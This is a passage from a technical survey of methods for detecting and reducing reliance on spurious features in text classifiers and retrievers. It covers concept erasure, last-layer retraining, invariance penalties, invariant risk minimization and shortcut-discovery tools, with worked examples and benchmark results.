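*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separates erasure methods that use covariances, such as LEACE and SPLINCE, from those that use predictors, such as INLP. LEACE trains no probe, so a few texts near a decision boundary can't determine what it removes. It also needs only one step, which reduces the embedding's covariance with the property to zero. Repeating the step removes nothing more, so LEACE can't gradually destroy the embedding as INLP can.

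Kumar and colleagues' objection about correlated task features applies to LEACE. In the example with relevance and length, a classifier that uses only the relevance coordinate ignores length before erasure but responds to it afterwards. LEACE would therefore fail their sanity check, which requires that removal not make a clean classifier depend on the property. LEACE avoids this problem when the property is uncorrelated with the task features in the fitting data, because it then leaves those features unchanged.

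### What can survive erasure

LEACE removes only the covariance between embeddings and a property, so it can miss a property that affects embeddings nonlinearly. In the earlier formality example, the coordinate has no covariance with how far a style is from ordinary writing. LEACE would therefore leave the embeddings unchanged, even though squaring the coordinate reveals the property perfectly.

A dense retriever that scores documents by dot product is linear in the document embedding, so after a property is erased, texts with and without it have the same average score for any fixed query. However, search results depend on the highest scores. Suppose the scores of human-written and machine-written documents are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, respectively. Then 2.3% of the human-written documents and 9.1% of the machine-written ones score above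 2, so machine-written documents would dominate the top ranks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that linear scores in general can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal.

Erasure that uses each text's label can even create nonlinear traces of the property. The post *oracle leace* from EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE's software, describes such a version and warns against training neural networks on its output. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 for human-written text and 0.75 for machine-written text. Subtracting 0.25 from the coordinate for every machine-written text makes the averages equal, but those texts now have values of −0.25 or 0.75, which no human-written text has. Ordinary LEACE applies the same formula to every text, so it can't add information about the label in this way.

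All these methods require the property to be known in advance, because the covariance c can't be calculated without labels. Labels are needed only for fitting, not for new texts. But if a collection's editors changed their style at some point without recording it, there are no labels for fitting LEACE. Fan and colleagues tried generating candidate features automatically, but erasing them did not measurably improve retrieval or similarity.

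Erasing a property also requires choosing how to measure it. An embedding that has no covariance with word count can still be correlated with the logarithm of word count, so erasing one measure of length may leave another. Properties with many categories need enough texts in each. Fan and colleagues found that erasing the source from embeddings of English news articles did not improve retrieval, but many of their dozens of sources had only a handful of articles. They suggest merging similar sources first, for example into local and national newspapers.

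## What extra information can separate causal from spurious features?

Someone with labels for a surface property can also leave the embeddings unchanged and retrain only the classifier. Other methods need different information, such as edited versions of the same text or data from several sources. A few are said to need only the usual task labels, but a single pooled dataset can't show which features are causal, so these methods must rely on an assumption instead.

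### Labels for the spurious feature

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). DFR first trains a network normally on all the data. It then discards the last layer, a linear classifier, and fits a new one by logistic regression to a smaller dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. The encoder doesn't change. The balanced dataset contains every example of the rarest combination and an equal number drawn from each of the others. The published version averages the classifier weights from ten such draws.

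The noisy setting from the discussion of whitening shows why this can work. With a spurious attribute that matched the label in 90% of examples, least squares gave the noisy causal feature a weight of 0.27 and the cleaner spurious one 0.58, and accuracy was only 13% where the attribute and the label disagreed. In balanced data, the spurious feature has no correlation with the label, so the weights become 0.5 and 0. Accuracy is then 84% whether or not the attribute agrees with the label. On the original mix, average accuracy falls from 91% to 84%, because the spurious feature was useful there. (Position-balanced training of retrievers rests on the same principle, but it changes the encoder too.)

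DFR can succeed only if ordinary training has put the causal feature into the embedding. On the Waterbirds images, an ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the test images had plain grey backgrounds. A network trained without the backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. However, when a simple digit predicted the label perfectly and the causal feature was a photograph of a car or truck, which is harder to learn, a new last layer could not recover the causal feature well.

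The text results are for BERT, and the table gives accuracy in percent. Group DRO, the strongest older method in the comparison, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss.

| Method | Group labels needed for | MultiNLI: worst group | MultiNLI: average | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
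| DFR | validation data | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

DFR performs nearly as well as Group DRO with far fewer group labels. On CivilComments, it loses about five points of average accuracy, the same kind of loss as in the calculation above.

These tests vary the association that the balancing removed. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that DFR needs a subset of data that the spurious feature doesn't affect. A subset balanced for negation may still be unbalanced for length. In one image experiment, retraining the last layer to rely less on backgrounds helped only slightly on ImageNet-R, whose images differ from the training data mainly in other ways.

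Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, report a similar contrast for text. In their runs, DFR raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 72.3% on HANS, the word-overlap test, but only from 62.9% to 63.1% on a separate set of stress tests for MultiNLI models.

The gain is in dispute, since Ravuru and Srivastava found DFR no better than ordinary training on HANS. They suggest that retraining the last layer can't correct syntactic patterns spread over three labels. The two papers define their groups differently and start from baselines ten points apart, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

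### Pairs of texts and the direction of cause

A pair of texts that differ only in a surface property carries more information than a label for that property, because it shows directly whether a predictor responds to the change. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. With enough pairs, one could simply penalise any difference between the two predictions. But it is hard to change, say, the tone of a whole review and nothing else. Training on edited texts doesn't always help either: Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that it generalised no better than training on unedited ones, on the inference dataset SNLI.

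Veitch and colleagues therefore ask what an invariant predictor would look like in ordinary data, where each text has a recorded value of Z but no edited counterpart. The answer depends on whether the label being predicted causes the text or the reverse.

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a review is about clothing. The label causes the text here, because people write about what they bought. Half of the reviews are about clothing, and 80% of the clothing reviews are favourable, compared with 20% of the others. A classifier that ignores tone might answer "clothing" for 90% of the clothing reviews and 10% of the others. It would then answer "clothing" for 74% of favourable reviews (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%) and 26% of unfavourable ones. Requiring these two rates to be equal would penalise the classifier even though it already ignores tone. The rates for favourable and unfavourable reviews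 should instead be equal within each category.

Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers will mark a review as helpful. The text causes the label, since readers vote after reading. Half of the reviews of each tone are detailed, and a classifier predicts "helpful" for exactly those. Suppose also that favourable reviews mostly concern books, and book buyers click "helpful" readily. Readers mark 90% of detailed favourable reviews and 50% of brief favourable ones as helpful, compared with 50% of detailed unfavourable reviews and 10% of brief unfavourable ones. Among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, the classifier predicts "helpful" for 64% of the favourable ones and 83% of the unfavourable ones. The right requirement here is that the classifier predict "helpful" equally often for both tones overall, as it does (50% for each), rather than equally often within each label.

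Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor must satisfy the matching condition, which they turn into a penalty on the distance between the two distributions of predictions. If the text causes the label but a purely spurious association comes from selection instead of confounding, the within-label condition applies. Search seems closer to the helpfulness case, because annotators usually judge relevance after reading. But if they judged only documents that an earlier search system had returned, selection may have created the association. Choosing the penalty therefore requires knowing how the labels arose.

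They trained BERT to recognise clothing reviews in data where a review's tone predicted its category, then swapped favourable adjectives for unfavourable ones and vice versa. The within-label penalty, the right choice here, made predictions more stable under the swap, while the overall penalty made them less stable. In a more artificial test, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that these words predicted a review's rating. At best, switching the altered words changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews with the within-label penalty and 2.8% with the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also greatly reduced accuracy.

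In MultiNLI, crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. As the theory predicts, penalizing the model's dependence on negation within each label clearly improved worst-group accuracy, while penalizing it across all labels together did not.

Veitch and colleagues also varied the association between tone and label in the test data. A classifier without a penalty predicted helpfulness worse than chance when the association was reversed strongly enough, while the matching penalty kept accuracy steadier. The method is designed for this shift, and its guarantee covers new data in which only the non-causal association changes, while the causal relations and the share of each label stay the same. They didn't test shifts outside that guarantee, such as reviews with unfamiliar vocabulary. The condition on predictions is necessary but not sufficient, because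 a predictor can meet it on average and still respond to an edit of a particular text.

### Editing texts to test a suspected shortcut

Edited texts can confirm that a classifier uses a particular shortcut, even when there are too few of them for training. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK procedure automates both the search for possible shortcuts and the test of whether the classifier uses them. They used it to find that BERT exploits nine of ten patterns in MultiNLI.

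A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never". Another language model checks the programs against sample texts. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

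Ravuru and Srivastava first look at examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts the usual label for these examples more often than for examples without the pattern, they test the pattern by editing. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct for 94. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the usual label significantly and by at least about three percentage points.

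The test results sometimes differ from what the statistics suggest. A premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no" has an odds ratio of 10.0 with the contradiction label, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the criterion for exploiting this pattern. RoBERTa also didn't use three other contradiction patterns that BERT used.

The same programs can label the whole training set, which gives DFR its groups without human annotation. On CivilComments, DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. The original DFR result for BERT, with hand-labelled groups, was 70.1%. UNMASK's patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups that the benchmark tracks, but not for "male" or "female".

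A simpler search, which picks the single words most strongly associated with a label, gave DFR a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical tests. But UNMASK's advantage depends on the repair method. With a product of experts, which trains the classifier alongside a model given only the patterns, the word-based search reached 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. UNMASK's version did better on harmless comments that mention a demographic group and worse on toxic ones.

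For natural language inference, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, but accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 80.1% to 80.2%. On the three parts of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset, the debiased model scored between 23% and 30%, worse than guessing among three labels. Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut that HANS exposes evidently does little for other kinds of difficulty.

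UNMASK is also limited to patterns a short program can detect, such as the number of words or list items, so it can't recognise a topic or a style. When a text contains several patterns, the editor normally removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes.

### Several environments

Sometimes nobody can name the spurious property, but the data comes from several known sources, or environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to use this information. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

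Suppose a relevance classifier is trained on 9,000 query–document pairs from web search and 1,000 from a help forum. Whether the document answers the query directly matches the relevance label in 75% of the pairs in both environments. Document length matches the label in 90% of the web pairs but only 20% of the forum pairs, where long posts tend to ramble. Length matches the label in 83% of the pooled pairs, so ordinary training favors length over directness.

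The usual version of IRM minimises

Σ Rₑ + λ Σ (dRₑ/dw)²

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies every score. The derivative is taken at w = 1. If it isn't zero, larger or smaller scores would suit that environment better, so the predictor isn't the best one there. For a predictor that gives a score of +s when a feature is present and −s when it is absent, the derivative under the logistic loss is

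s × (predicted match rate − actual match rate)

| Predictor | s | Predicted match rate | Derivative, web | Derivative, forum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.10 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 1.59 | 83% | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

With a large enough λ, the trained model therefore does not use length, even though length predicts relevance better in the pooled data. In a third collection where length is unrelated to relevance, the direct-answer predictor would still be right 75% of the time and the length predictor 50%.

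Two environments may be too few when there is more than one spurious feature. Suppose length matches relevance in 80% of web pairs and 90% of forum pairs, an early answer matches it in 90% and 80%, and the two features are independent given the label. A predictor that counts how many of these features a document has then behaves identically in both environments, because both features match the label in 72% of pairs, only one does in 26% and neither does in 2%. IRM can't penalise this predictor, although it uses only spurious features. In the linear model studied in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), the number of environments has to exceed the number of spurious features.

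IRM can also reject a causal feature, because it treats whatever stays constant as causal, and in real data the causal relation may vary a little too. If the forum's annotators were careless, for example, a direct answer might match their labels in only 65% of pairs, and the penalty would then count against directness.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image benchmarks. With careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well as the best of them. Most of those benchmarks involve broad changes, such as from photographs to sketches, rather than the reversal of a single association. IRM may therefore still help in cases like the example, but these results give little reason to rely on it as a general defence against new domains.

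Environments have a different use in dense retrieval. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Momentum Adversarial Domain Invariant Representations* (Xin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) trains a retriever using a source collection with relevance labels and a target collection without them. A domain classifier learns to predict which collection a text came from based on its embedding, while the encoder learns to produce embeddings that make this difficult. The method, MoDIR, outperformed its baselines on more than ten BEIR datasets. The relative gain was over 10% on the datasets that Xin and colleagues consider sensitive enough to compare dense retrievers.

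IRM requires a stable relation between features and labels, whereas domain-invariant training requires embeddings to be similar across collections. Requiring similar embeddings can be harmful. For example, the vocabulary that distinguishes medical abstracts from web pages also determines which queries an abstract answers. Veitch and colleagues similarly note that there is no reason to expect a review's quality to be independent of the website it comes from. MoDIR's results suggest that on BEIR the benefits outweighed any such loss. They don't show which surface properties the retriever stopped using, and each gain is for a kind of shift that the training was meant to handle.

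### One dataset and a causal model

Wang and Jordan try to find causal features without environments or labels for the spurious feature. They assume that nothing influences both a text and its label, and that an unobserved common cause, C, accounts for the correlations between different parts of the text. In reviews, C might be the writer's habits.

They score a feature by the probability that adding it would produce the label and removing it would take the label away. No dataset shows both outcomes for the same text. But Wang and Jordan prove that, for a feature value z and a label y, this probability is at least

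the average over C of [ P(Y = y | Z = z, C) − P(Y = y | Z ≠ z, C) ]

One can estimate this from a single dataset if three conditions hold. The text must reveal C. Every value of the relevant parts of the text must be possible at every value of C. Those parts must also not be so redundant that some combinations of their values never occur.

Suppose half of all reviewers are chatty and the other half terse. Chatty reviewers use the word "also" in 75% of their reviews, and terse reviewers use it in 25%. Chatty reviewers write positive reviews 80% of the time and terse reviewers 40% of the time, whether or not the review contains "also". Overall, 70% of reviews with "also" are positive, compared with 50% of reviews without it, so the word looks informative. Within each group of reviewers, the difference is zero, and the bound is also zero.

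Wang and Jordan's algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, estimates C with a factor model, which explains many correlated variables by a few hidden ones. It then searches for features with a high bound. They tested it on reviews that they represented by word counts. When they added words such as "also" and "an" to positive training reviews, logistic regression relied on those words and lost accuracy on reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows accuracy in percent on three other review datasets, where the shifted test reviews make spurious features misleading:

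| Dataset | Logistic regression: ordinary test | Logistic regression: shifted test | CAUSAL-REP: ordinary test | CAUSAL-REP: shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 64.2 |
| IMDB-S | 83.6 | 57.0 | 68.2 | 62.1 |
| Kindle | 85.0 | 46.8 | 61.8 | 57.2 |

CAUSAL-REP is much more consistent, but partly because it does much worse on ordinary reviews. On Kindle, it gains 10 points on the shifted test and loses 23 on the ordinary one. The loss is probably because it also discards causal features that are closely tied to C, a limitation Wang and Jordan acknowledge. If a causal feature and a spurious one always occur together, CAUSAL-REP discards both.

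Wang and Jordan's theorem doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new data either. The effect of adding a feature depends on the rest of the text, so the score can change when the mix of texts changes. Their text experiments used word counts, not embeddings from a neural encoder, so they provide no direct evidence about the systems that most of this literature covers.

### Using a weak model's mistakes

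Korakakis and colleagues propose interpolated learning, which uses a small model's mistakes in place of group labels. They train TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on the task. They treat the examples it misclassifies as minority examples, meaning ones that break the usual pattern, and the rest as majority examples.

While training the main model, they mix each majority example's embedding with that of a random minority example with the same label:

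z = (1 − λ) × majority embedding + λ × minority embedding

The mixing proportion λ is random, between 0 and 0.5. In a toy embedding with one coordinate for entailment and one for word overlap, an ordinary entailment pair might be (1, 1) and one with little overlap might be (1, −1). Giving the low-overlap pair a weight of λ = 0.4 produces the mixture (1, 0.2), which keeps the entailment signal and loses most of the overlap signal. Unlike DFR, the method also updates the encoder.

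It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6%, a larger gain than DePro or Kernel-Whitening reported, with almost no loss on MultiNLI (84.9% to 84.6%). On CivilComments, accuracy on minority groups rose from 63.5% to 73.9%. Korakakis and colleagues also tested shifts that were not designed around a known shortcut. On GLUE-X, which tests models on data from other domains, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 69.3% to 72.4%, while three competing methods gained at most 0.6 points. On the stress tests for MultiNLI models, where DFR had barely helped, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.5%. These results are the best evidence that any of these methods helps beyond the targeted shortcut, though they come from one group's experiments.

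This approach implicitly assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the causal feature, so that a weak model picks up the shortcut and fails on the exceptions. If the causal feature were easier to learn, the weak model's mistakes would mark the wrong examples. The assumption seems to hold on the benchmarks. TinyBERT misclassified 95% of MultiNLI's known minority examples, though that figure doesn't show how many of its other mistakes were on examples that were merely difficult or mislabeled.

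Wrong labels are an obvious danger, since a weak model will usually disagree with them and those examples will count as misclassified. Korakakis and colleagues made 5% of the training labels wrong and report 63.9% on HANS for interpolated learning and 38.1% for ordinary training. But ordinary training's accuracy on MultiNLI also fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

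The method doesn't remove word overlap from the embedding, and it doesn't need to, because the inference task depends on overlap. The compression score for overlap fell only from 2.9 to 2.7, which is within the variation between runs.

### Looking at how training moves a classifier

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) describes BEE, a method that looks for shortcuts in the weights of a linear probe. It can do so even if the data contains no exceptions for a weak model to get wrong. Each class's weights start as the embedding of the class's name, so the probe at first assigns a text to the class whose name is most similar to it. Training then moves the weights. If comments that mention a religion are often toxic in the training data, the weights for "toxic" may move towards the embedding of that religion's name.

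To detect such movement, Păduraru and colleagues extract frequent phrases from the training texts and use a language model to remove those related to the classes themselves. They score each remaining phrase by its similarity to a class's weights minus its lowest similarity to any class's weights, and treat the highest-scoring phrases as suspected spurious features.

They tested some of the suspected spurious correlations in an image classifier. For example, BEE had linked firemen to the class "fire truck". The classifier recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 generated pictures of one. When the pictures also showed firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of them and labelled 93.4% "fire truck".

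A text classifier with no training on the task compared each comment with written descriptions of the classes. Adding BEE's suspect phrases to those descriptions raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 33.1% to 53.2% but lowered average accuracy from 80.2% to 71.0%. This experiment tests the shift between demographic groups that CivilComments was built to measure, so it doesn't show whether the phrases would help on comments from another site.

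BEE relies on the language model's judgement of which phrases are causally unrelated to a class. If the model removes a real shortcut from the list, BEE can't find it, and if it leaves in a causal feature, BEE may report that feature as spurious. BEE also requires the shortcut to have a name whose embedding resembles the shortcut's effect on other texts. This is plausible for a religion or a profession, but much less so for length or answer position. For example, the phrase "a long document" is itself short, and its embedding may represent the subject of long documents instead of the property of being long.
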